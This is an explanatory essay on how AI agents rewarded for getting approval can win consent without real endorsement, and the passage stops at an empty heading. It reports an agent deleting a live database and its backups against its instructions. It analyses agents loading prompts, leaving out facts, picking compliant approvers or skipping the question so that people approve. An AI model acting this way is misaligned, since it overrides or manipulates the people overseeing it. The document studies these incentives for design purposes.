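# How approval-seeking AI agents can obtain consent without genuine endorsement

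## What a yes shows, and what it does not

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running a program, sending a message or buying a service. Many agents must ask a person before they take certain actions. An approval-seeking agent is one whose reward depends on asking for that permission or on getting it. The agent earns this reward even if the person says yes without reading the request, understanding it or agreeing with its consequences.

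Suppose a company pays a provider to back up its files every night, so that it can recover anything a fault destroys or an employee deletes. The finance director has told the company's office agent to reduce software costs, and the agent has found a backup provider that charges $400 a month less. The new provider keeps old versions of files for thirty days instead of a year, and the current provider will erase its copies when the contract ends. Before switching, the agent must send a permission prompt, a message that asks a person to allow or refuse one action. The office manager receives this prompt: "Switch to the new backup provider and save $400 a month?" She clicks Allow, and a log records her name, the time and the approval.

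The office manager's click is her consent, a recorded yes that a person can also give by a word or a signature. Endorsement is harder to obtain. It is agreement by an informed and attentive person that would hold if someone put the question fairly in another way. A colleague could test for it by asking her whether the company should give up eleven months of old file versions to save $400 a month. She might well say yes again, since plenty of companies never open a file version older than a month. But if she says no, she did not endorse the change, even though the log records her approval.

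### Why designers want agents to ask

People have good reasons to make agents ask for approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* that people should keep control over how an agent pursues its goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some incidents that make such checks attractive. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program's code) from a shared server. Another tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that were trying to help but took steps the user had not intended.

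A case from April 2026 resembles the backup example. A programming agent working for PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted thirty hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Nothing outside the agent enforced that rule. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that the hosting company's system let a single call delete the data and the backups without any confirmation. The hosting company later stepped in, and PC Gamer's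 *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* credits it with a happy ending. A permission prompt would have given a person the chance to stop the deletion, provided they read it.

Designers can block an action until somebody clicks to approve it. They can also train the agent to ask. This training uses a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For the office agent, the rule might add a point for every purchase with an approval in the log and subtract several for a purchase without one. A program can check the log instantly, but it has no comparable way to check what the office manager understood when she clicked.

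### Two meanings of informed consent

Medicine has faced this gap between a yes and genuine endorsement for decades, because hospitals also need a record they can file. In the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) argue that "informed consent" has two very different meanings.

One sense of consent is autonomous authorisation, which a patient gives when she has substantial understanding, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorises a professional to do something. Faden and Beauchamp emphasise the authorising. To authorise an act is to take on responsibility for it and give another person the authority to carry it out, and someone can go along with a plan without doing either. In their example, a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not give permission for it. On this account, an office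 manager who clicks Allow only to clear a box from her screen has not authorised a change of provider, because she never meant to.

The other meaning is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of an institution. Faden and Beauchamp invent a case in which a person authorises autonomously but does not meet the rules. Carol, who is nineteen, decides after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin sister. She is well informed and has expected the question for years, but her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one, so her consent has no legal effect. They illustrate the reverse with a North Carolina statute. As they describe it, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not.

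Faden and Beauchamp call an authorisation a "false positive" if it meets the formal requirements although the person did not act with substantial autonomy. Any set of consent rules will allow some false positives, and Faden and Beauchamp do not think anyone can set an acceptable percentage. They propose that, other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and allows fewer false positives.

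The office agent is rewarded for effective consent. The designer chose this reward for the same reason that institutions write rules about forms and signatures, which Faden and Beauchamp say are easier to monitor and enforce. A hospital's false positives come mostly from haste and bad explanations. The office agent, however, earns the same point for a false positive as for a genuine authorisation, so it has no reason to prefer the genuine kind.

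Faden and Beauchamp would object to using the term "informed consent" here, because they reserve it for medicine and research. They grant that the term could cover any substantially autonomous authorisation, but deny that the documents on the subject have ever used it so widely. Applying their distinction to software is an analogy, though it seems a fair one, since people can sign something without understanding it whether or not it concerns surgery.

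### How each condition can fail

The usual conditions of valid consent are information, understanding, voluntariness and competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* combines the first two, so that consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision. Each of these conditions can fail in the backup case.

The agent's prompt gave too little information, because it mentioned the saving but not the shorter version history. Courts and ethicists have used three standards for what doctors should disclose: what the profession conventionally mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own aims. The last two could differ for the office manager. A reasonable customer might not care about file versions from last spring, but her company may be in a dispute with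 a supplier that depends on a contract drafted then. Faden and Beauchamp add that disclosure is not strictly necessary, because a physician who undergoes a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without being told anything. Likewise, a systems administrator who knew both providers' terms could have approved the one-line prompt with full understanding.

A longer prompt might not have helped the office manager. If it had ended with "retention 30d rolling, prior snapshots not migrated", it would have included all the information, but she might not have understood that it meant losing last year's files. A doctor who states a prognosis in obscure Latin terms creates the same problem.

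Voluntariness is less likely to fail outright. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she consents, and an office agent will seldom threaten anyone. Faden and Beauchamp's condition is broader and requires substantial freedom from control by others. If the agent holds up the payroll run on the last day of the month until the office manager answers its question about backups, the manager is under pressure that has nothing to do with the merits of either provider.

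Faden and Beauchamp argue that the core meaning of competence is the ability to perform a task, so it makes little sense to call a person competent without saying at what. Competence also varies over time and comes in degrees. Faced with the same operation, an experienced surgeon will probably be better able to decide than a scared young recruit. Institutions set a threshold of competence and accept consent from everyone above it. A company's permission settings do the same when they list who may approve a purchase. The office manager is on the list because she is good at ordering furniture and renewing leases. The settings also let her approve the backup contract, and the log entry would look the same if the head of IT had approved it.

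Some philosophers think this standard for consent is too demanding. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that consent is valid when it represents an autonomous authorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several writers who hold that consent can be valid despite poor understanding, provided that the person seeking it gave the other side a real opportunity to understand, committed no fraud and treated them fairly. On that view, an office manager who ignores a clear and complete prompt has still consented, and the company must accept the consequences of her carelessness. That seems right for many everyday approvals, but it helps little with approval-seeking agents, because it makes valid consent depend entirely on the fairness of the one who asks, and an agent rewarded for a yes has a stake in the answer. The encyclopedia also notes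 that the case for requiring consent procedures is stronger when the act is riskier and when the practitioner has greater conflicts of interest and less supervision.

### Yudkowsky on influencing the user

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described the problem before companies had agents of this kind to deploy. His *User manipulation* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad abilities at or above the human level. It states that if any of an AGI's goals involve steps that interact with its users, the system has by default an incentive to "optimize" those users, that is, to influence them as a means to its goal. This includes a system that takes instructions, because it will forecast more success when the instructions are easier.

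*User maximization* (Yudkowsky, 2016) states the argument more exactly. Suppose a system chooses its behaviour to maximise X, the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the formula treats the instructions as fixed, the system can raise X only by getting better at the work. If it treats them as a variable that the system's behaviour can change, the system can also raise X by getting the user to ask for something easier. Replacing "the system carries out the instructions" with "the approver says yes" makes the formula describe a reward for consent, of the kind that the researcher Stuart Armstrong has analysed.

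In a related example, one user holds up objects in front of a camera, and a second user (User2) presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, points out that the goals "strawberries" and "events that make User2 press the button" fit this training data equally well. A system that had learned the button goal might study User2's psychology and find other ways to get the button pressed. The office agent's log has the same ambiguity. Changes that the company would endorse and events that make the office manager click Allow will coincide in most of the training data, but not in cases like the backup contract.

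Yudkowsky still saw a use for asking the user. The same list of open problems says that a safe system should query the user before it takes on new resources. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on Arbital, the reference site where he published these notes, gives the chance to query the user before and during a task as one reason a system with limited tasks might be safer. But the entry also lists "Querying the AGI user" as an unsolved problem and names two difficulties: deciding what to ask about and not manipulating the user.

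In the discussion below that entry, Yudkowsky argues with Paul Christiano, who favoured agents that predict what a person would approve and act on the prediction. Yudkowsky worried that strong optimisation would find the proposals that a person approves by mistake. Christiano thought that a good predictor of human judgement would avoid most disasters, but he granted that something may go wrong if a system optimises its plans to escape objection, and said that this should never happen. Rewarding a system for approvals deliberately creates that pressure. All of this is reasoning about what follows from a goal, without experiments, and it does not show how often a trained system would act on such an incentive.

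### Five routes to a yes

An agent can obtain consent without endorsement in five ways. The wording of a request can suggest the answer, as "save $400 a month?" does. The request can leave out a fact that would have changed the answer. It can arrive when the approver is tired, busy or distracted, such as at ten to six on a Friday. The agent can send it to the person most likely to agree, here the office manager rather than the administrator who once spent a week restoring lost files. Finally, the agent can ask so often that people stop reading, or repeat a refused request until somebody gives in.

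None of these requires a lie, and every word of the backup prompt was true. Medical ethicists have long recognised that a doctor can deceive without lying, for example by hiding a grave prognosis. Opinion is less settled on milder cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a report so that the whole feels more hopeful. It leaves open how far this invalidates the patient's consent.

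None of these routes requires the agent to have an aim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes intent from incentive, which it counts as present whenever a behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. These routes require neither. A programmer may have put the saving first because it was the purpose of the task, and the retention period may be missing because the text box holds only eighty characters. The agent may ask on Friday evening because that is when it finished comparing prices, and the prompt may go to whoever is online. A cautious permission setting is enough to cause repeated prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers who faced dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, and approved 97% of the prompts.

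A designer who notices that approval prompts are limited to eighty characters can raise the limit. But if the agent is rewarded for each approval, and short prompts win more approvals than long ones, it will learn to write short prompts even when it has room for more.

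## Why a reward for permission gives a reason to shape the answer

An agent can have a reason to push for a yes even under a reward that most people would call sensible. Armstrong gives a medical example in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). An AI knows that an operation would help a patient, but it cannot operate without her consent. As a first approximation, he writes its reward like this:

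R = I(consent) · R(operation) + I(no consent) · R(no operation)

The indicator I(consent) equals 1 if the patient says yes and 0 if she says no. I(no consent) is the reverse, so only one half of the formula counts for any given answer. R(operation) scores the outcome for a patient who agreed to surgery, and R(no operation) scores the outcome for one who declined. After a refusal, the AI gains nothing by operating anyway, which is what a hospital would want. But the AI can also affect the patient's answer, and if R(operation) is larger, it scores higher by persuading her to agree. In a footnote, Armstrong says the fundamental problem is to define which ways of convincing her are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent.

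### The backup case in numbers

Suppose the office agent scores 10 if the company switches backup provider and 1 if it stays. A plain prompt, which mentions the thirty-day limit on old file versions, gets a yes from the office manager 40% of the time. A loaded prompt, which mentions only the saving, gets one 70% of the time. The expected reward is each score multiplied by its probability:

- Plain prompt: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6
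- Loaded prompt: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3

If p is the probability of a yes, the expected reward is 1 + 9p. Each extra percentage point of approval adds 0.09, whether the agent gained it by finding a better provider or by dropping a sentence from the prompt. The figures are invented, but the agent gains from using the loaded prompt as long as switching scores higher than staying and that prompt wins more approvals. If staying scored higher, the agent would have a reason to word the prompt so that she refused.

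Armstrong's *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018) describes a cruder case. A bot guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. It can earn more by telling users the password when it asks for it. The loaded prompt is similar because it supplies the answer along with the question.

A designer who wants the agent to ask more often might add 2 points for every prompt. This raises the totals to 6.6 and 9.3 but leaves the gap at 2.7, so the bonus encourages the agent to ask without encouraging it to ask fairly.

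Equal pay after a yes or a no does close the gap. If each answer earns 5 points, both prompts have an expected reward of 5. Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) develops a general form of this idea for agents that change their goals in response to human feedback. He expected a very powerful system to get the feedback it wanted by threats, and a weaker one to use "social manipulation and leading questioning". His remedy compensates the agent whenever its goal changes. If the goal moves from v to w, the agent's total becomes

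U = w + E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w) + past constants

The second term is what the agent expected to score if it had kept goal v, and the third is what it expects to score now that it has goal w. The past constants are the compensation from earlier changes. Suppose the office agent expected to score 4 under its old goal. After a yes, it expects 10 from the switch and receives compensation of 4 − 10 = −6, for a total of 4. After a no, it expects 1 and receives 4 − 1 = 3, so the total is again 4. Because the compensation is fixed when the answer arrives, the agent still does best by carrying out that answer well. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) presents this type of indifferent agent as avoiding the manipulation problem entirely.

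The drawback is that the agent no longer gains anything from a good answer. A prompt that reads "Proceed?" earns the agent as much reward as a clear account of both contracts, and if the clear account takes more effort to write, the agent does better with the one-word prompt. Armstrong deliberately accepted this loss. He thought that a powerful system with a strong drive to improve its values would be dangerous, because nobody knows how it would try to improve them. He preferred to make the system indifferent and put any drive to learn in a separate module that people could adjust. Someone other than the agent therefore has to decide when to ask for permission and what the prompt must contain.

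### When the agent does better by not asking

Unlike the office agent, which cannot switch providers without a click, many agents can act without permission and are only trained to prefer asking. Such agents can do better by not asking. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave an example while trying to explain one of Armstrong's results in plain terms. In it, a designer sets the rewards so that asking a person whether to do something always scores higher than doing it. The agent is deciding whether to give someone heroin, and it learns its reward function from how the person reacts.

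| | Rewards it learns if it gives heroin without asking | Rewards it learns if it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Giving heroin | 5 | −1 |
| Asking first | 7 | 1 |

Asking earns 2 points more than acting in both columns, but the agent's choice also decides which column applies. If it gives the heroin, it sees a look of ecstasy, learns the left-hand rewards and collects 5. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns the right-hand rewards and collects 1. So it gives the heroin without asking. To make the agent prefer asking, the designer would have to raise the bonus for asking from 2 points to more than 6.

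Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* (2012) had already described a similar fault. An agent does not know whether people want cake or death and considers each equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first without penalty. In the version Armstrong calls naive, the agent judges the future by its present, undecided values, so a cake counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5. If it asks, it will do whichever the programmer names, for an expected score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause the deaths and score 1.5.

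This problem goes away if the agent values each outcome by the goal that will be correct in that case. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, compared with 1.5 for silence, so the agent asks. The problem returns once the agent can predict the answer. If it has worked out that the programmer will say cake, asking is worth only 1, while silence is still worth 1.5. This is because its learning rule changes its goals when it hears an answer, but not when it predicts one. An office agent would be in the same position if its rules forbade a purchase after a refusal but did not cover purchases that nobody had been asked about.

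To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no action should change, on average, the probability that a given goal is the correct one:

E[ p(u is correct | action a) ] = p(u is correct), for every action a and every goal u

Ordinary evidence already works like this. Someone who looks out of the window may become surer that it is raining or that it is dry, but she cannot plan to become surer that it is dry. A person's answer breaks the rule whenever the agent can steer it. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (2016) describes a world with a hundred people called Harry who would say cake and one Gertrude who would say death. The agent can easily steer the answer because it chooses whom to ask.

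### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned this requirement into a theory. Their agent learns its reward function while pursuing it, so human feedback becomes a target for it to optimise. Some researchers want to build agents like this. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to adjust an agent's reward function during learning, using feedback such as user satisfaction.

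In the theory, a history, h, is everything the agent does and observes. A learning process, ρ, is any rule that assigns probabilities, written P(R | h, ρ), to reward functions once the history is complete. This definition includes the rule "switching is right if the manager clicked Allow" as well as a rule that lets the agent write down its own reward.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only ever learns facts about the environment, μ, that lie outside the agent's control. Formally, there must be some fixed rule η that links environments to reward functions, such that

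P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all environments μ

Here ξ is the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible environments before it acts. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Riggability is about averages. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities they have after history h. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h),

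Σ P(h | π, ξ) · e(h), summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy π, that is, for every way the agent might choose its actions, and if this stays true at each later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the expected result towards a reward function it finds easier to satisfy. The office manager's click is riggable. A plain prompt gives an expected reward function of 0.4 R(switch) + 0.6 R(stay), and a loaded one gives 0.7 R(switch) + 0.3 R(stay).

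Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which pays 10, or a doctor, which pays 1, and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, the child is discovering a settled fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because each says banker half the time. But whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that unriggable learning resembles a treatment with no effect on average, and uninfluenceable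 learning one with no effect on any individual. A company that tested two prompts and found equal approval rates would have checked only the average. Switching from one prompt to the other might still turn some refusals into approvals and just as many approvals into refusals.

An agent can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, the chance that it is rewarded for a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

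Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function after each history as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. An agent that maximises its value under an unriggable process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy under every candidate reward function. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions, of a type that preserves weighted averages, leads the agent to pick such a policy. For example, if the mother says banker, the father says doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the career, the child still asks her because it gets 9 points instead of 1. Asking the father would have scored 1 point more under either reward function.

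Armstrong and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid of twelve squares, where an agent could walk to some money, a stethoscope or either parent, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. They counted the mother's answer as correct. One agent obeyed whichever parent it asked first. The other, a counterfactual agent, did what the mother would tell it to do if it went to her.

| What the parents would say | Obeys the first parent it asks | Counterfactual agent |
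|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 (visits the mother, then takes the money) | 9.9 (goes straight to the money) |
| Both doctor | −0.1 (asks nobody and takes the money) | 0.9 (takes the stethoscope) |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 (asks the father, who is nearer) | 5.0 (asks the mother) |
| Certain to agree | 5.2 (asks the father) | 5.2 (asks the father) |

When the mother favours banking, her answer tells the first agent nothing new. The agent goes to her only because its rule requires her answer in the history, much as an approval-seeking agent needs a yes in the log. When both parents favour medicine, their answers would also tell it nothing new, and it avoids hearing them. The simulation has only 36 possible states, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show what a large trained model would do.

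The counterfactual agent is also the proposed fix. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody writes on a note. If they wrote the note an hour ago, the reward is uninfluenceable. If they will write it an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. The reward becomes uninfluenceable again if it is defined as what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. An office agent built this way would pursue the answer that the manager would have given to a fixed, neutral prompt, which comes close to endorsement. But the agent would have to predict that answer, and someone would have to define the neutral prompt. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

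A commenter on Armstrong's summary of the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), raises a more basic objection. If an agent's reward is certain to be how much its teacher smiles, the reward function never changes and the agent can't rig it, but the agent still has a reason to drug the teacher. The objection also applies to consent. An agent that earns a point for each Allow in the log has a fixed reward function that passes the test, but it still gains by influencing whether the person clicks Allow.

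### Keeping the answer out of the path to reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for designs in which an agent gains nothing from interfering with its own reward. They draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The manager's click lies on such a path, because the prompt affects the click and the click affects the reward.

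In the running example, the designer wants an agent to collect diamonds, but its first reward function wrongly rewards collecting rocks. The agent can correct the error by walking past the user, but it can also change the reward settings itself. A standard agent that maximises the reward it receives changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

One remedy is to have the agent judge the future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by making a later one more generous. If it also plans for the effects of a later change, it will leave the settings alone but avoid the user to protect its current goal. If it plans as though no change were coming, it has no reason to avoid the user or alter the settings.

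Under another design, direct learning, the reward depends on what the user really wants, and the user's answers are only evidence of it. Given some assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the answers is to make them more informative. Direct learning reverses the result in the backup case. Suppose the manager would endorse the switch 40% of the time, and the plain prompt gets a yes in exactly those cases. The loaded prompt also gets a yes in another 30% of cases, where she would not endorse the switch. An endorsed switch still scores 10 and staying scores 1, but an unendorsed switch now scores 0. The plain prompt's expected reward is still 4.6, while the loaded prompt's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3.

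One of the assumptions is that the user's answers do not themselves enter the reward. Consent does not fit this assumption well. A patient's yes is evidence that surgery suits her, but it also permits the surgeon to operate, which is why Armstrong's formula includes the answer directly in the reward. Direct learning also needs a model of how likely each answer is, given what the person wants. The agent never observes the true reward, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to supply this model. They add that an agent eager for information might interrogate the user.

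In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) collect approval for an action chosen separately from the one the agent carries out, so that the agent's action cannot improve its own rating. They show that this gives the agent the right incentives for a natural class of feedback corruption.

### The dispute between Shah and Armstrong

Researchers disagree about whether a well-designed agent would rig its learning. In the comments on *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* (2016), a critic told Armstrong that no Bayesian agent, meaning one that learns by updating probabilities on evidence, would do so. The critic argued that an agent that doesn't notice its effect on what people say has no reason to exploit that effect, while one that does notice will discount what they say. The critic thought manipulation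 could arise only if designers dictated how the agent must update on what it hears or made people's preferences depend on what the agent does, and doubted that anyone would do either. But a company dictates how its agent updates when it counts every click on Allow as approval.

Shah made a related argument in 2020, in reply to Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. He agreed that the problem arises if one part of an AI estimates what people want by a fixed rule and another part maximises that estimate, because the second part does best by rigging the first. But in an assistance game, a single agent does both jobs. It works with a person to maximise a reward function that never changes and that only the person knows. The best policy must treat everything the agent sees as evidence about this function, so the agent cannot expect to push the evidence in a direction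 it chooses. Such an agent might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, and wrongly conclude that they love it, but it would not give them heroin in order to produce that conclusion.

Armstrong replied that everything depends on what he calls the bridging law, the assumption that connects what people say and do with what they want. Someone who keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant probably likes it, but he points out that the orders show little if the owner is a mobster to whom the diner owes money. Assistance games usually assume that people know what they want and act more or less rationally. Suppose the AI then learns that people refuse heroin if asked beforehand and accept it if asked after they have been given some, and that the right phrasing can turn the first answer into a yes. If these people are rational, only a compound reward function can explain them:

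R = I(asked) · R(no heroin) + I(forced) · R(heroin)

An AI that believes this may decide to force heroin on people and think it is serving their wishes. *Heroin model*, another of Armstrong's posts, reaches this result even though its AI treats human preferences as a historical fact it cannot change. The office agent could make the same mistake if it assumed that the manager always knows what she wants. It would conclude from the 40% and the 70% that she sometimes wants the switch when the prompt mentions savings but not when it mentions old files. It would then count every yes as endorsed, and the expected rewards would return to 4.6 and 7.3.

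A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that people do not choose whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour would be the same if the case where it does were worth 1,000 points less. Their behaviour alone is therefore not enough to establish that the AI would force the drug on them. Armstrong agreed that the model needs a way to put different utility functions on a common scale.

Shah and Armstrong turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Shah said he had claimed only that an assistance game's optimal policy does not rig learning relative to the game's own prior, not that such a game is automatically safe. Armstrong added a note to his post saying that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah, and he agreed that there can be no rigging when the prior and the updates concern things the AI cannot influence. He warned that a process can appear to meet this condition and still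 be riggable, for example if it starts at 50-50 between cake and death and updates on whatever the programmer says.

Shah's argument holds if the agent has an accurate account of how people's answers relate to what they want, and Armstrong's examples show how hard that condition is to meet. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, gives a further reason to doubt that an agent could meet it. Nobody can infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without assumptions about how rational they are, even by favouring the simplest explanation. An agent with a perfect log of approvals would still need someone to tell it how strongly a yes to a loaded question indicates what the person wants.

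### How far the agent has to maximise

The proofs concern agents that choose the best available policy, and Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities. Real agents know less and optimise less thoroughly. Everitt and colleagues expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, though they think such a system might not need advanced causal reasoning.

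Training could produce loaded prompts even if nothing in the agent represents the manager's psychology. If the office agent tries both wordings and the loaded one earns more points, training will make the loaded one more common. But training cannot reinforce a wording the agent never tries, and an agent that must use a fixed template has no wording to choose. An agent that learned to write full and balanced requests from human examples might keep doing so through a short period of training on approvals. Only tests on trained systems, such as experiments with simulated users, can show how strongly the incentive affects an agent's behavior.

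A designer can also outweigh this incentive by penalizing loaded wording. In the backup case, the penalty must average more than 2.7 points per loaded prompt, so if reviewers catch one in ten, they must deduct more than 27 points for each one they catch.

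## Leading questions, framing and defaults

An agent can change an approver's answer without changing the facts it gives her. Suppose a rule requires the office agent to mention both the saving and the shorter file history. It could write, "May I switch us to a backup provider that costs $400 a month less and keeps old file versions for thirty days instead of a year?" It could also write, "Should the company give up eleven months of old file versions to save $400 a month?" The two prompts contain the same information, and an office manager who considered only that information would answer both the same way.

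Since 1940, survey researchers have used the split ballot to test whether a question's wording affects the answers. They divide people at random into two groups, ask each group a different version of the question and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

### Allow or forbid

Donald Rugg published the best-known split ballot in 1941. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes how half the sample heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" while the other half heard it with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

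*Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) offers a different explanation, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. People who don't care about an issue support neither allowing it nor forbidding it, so they say no to both questions. This matters for permission prompts because a no to "Allow the switch?" stops the agent, while a no to "Do you want to block the switch?" lets it go ahead. In Rugg's figures, changing the verb raises permission from 25% to 46%. Under the previous section's scoring, which adds 0.09 points for each extra percentage point of approval, a gain that large would add 1.9 points to the office agent's score.

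The gap has turned up many times since. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, as part of a programme whose data archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, covers more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. Frankovic reports that in a 1989 American survey 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. But in the same survey series that year, the wording made no real difference for a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, pooled all the forbid/allow research since 1940 and found that the effect was quite large on average but varied enormously in size, so a change of verb will not always produce a 21-point gap.

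The verb in a question may also affect how people think before they answer. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. People considering whether to forbid something judged the two sides' arguments more evenly, and moved further from their original opinion, than people considering whether to allow it. If this carries over to approvals, an approver who sees the prompt "Allow?" would rely more on her first inclination. This would help an agent that proposes a way to save money to an approver who already likes saving money.

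### Gains and losses

A framing effect is a change in someone's answer caused by describing the same facts differently. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reviews valence framing, in which one description gives the good outcomes, such as lives saved, and the other gives the bad ones, such as lives lost.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would. Only 22% chose the certain programme, although, as in the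 first group, it would leave 200 people alive and 400 dead. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found the effect again, but at about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half its original size.

Some of this gap may come from how people interpret the wording. "Two hundred people will be saved" can be read as "at least two hundred", and David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly". Other researchers have found that the effect persists after such clarifications. The ambiguity is a practical problem either way, because an office manager who reads that a provider "keeps old file versions for thirty days" could easily take this as a minimum.

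A medical study comes closer to an ordinary request for consent. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, physicians and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term prospects but carried a risk of dying during or soon after the operation. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who saw the figures as chances of survival and 44% of those who saw them as chances of death, and physicians were no less affected by the wording than patients.

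### The tendency to agree

People often agree with a statement simply because someone presents it to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a separate group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Since the groups were random samples of the same population, at least 17% of people would presumably have agreed with whichever statement they were given. When the researchers asked a third group to choose between the two explanations, 46% blamed individuals.

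An agent that asks "Switching provider is the best option here. OK to proceed?" invites the same kind of agreement. If it asks "Switch provider or stay?" instead, the office manager can choose either answer without contradicting anyone.

Acquiescence seems to conflict with the forbid/allow results, in which indifferent people say no to both questions. It is hard to predict which tendency will be stronger for a given prompt, but an agent that learns by trial and error can find wording that gets approval without making that prediction.

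### A reason, even an empty one

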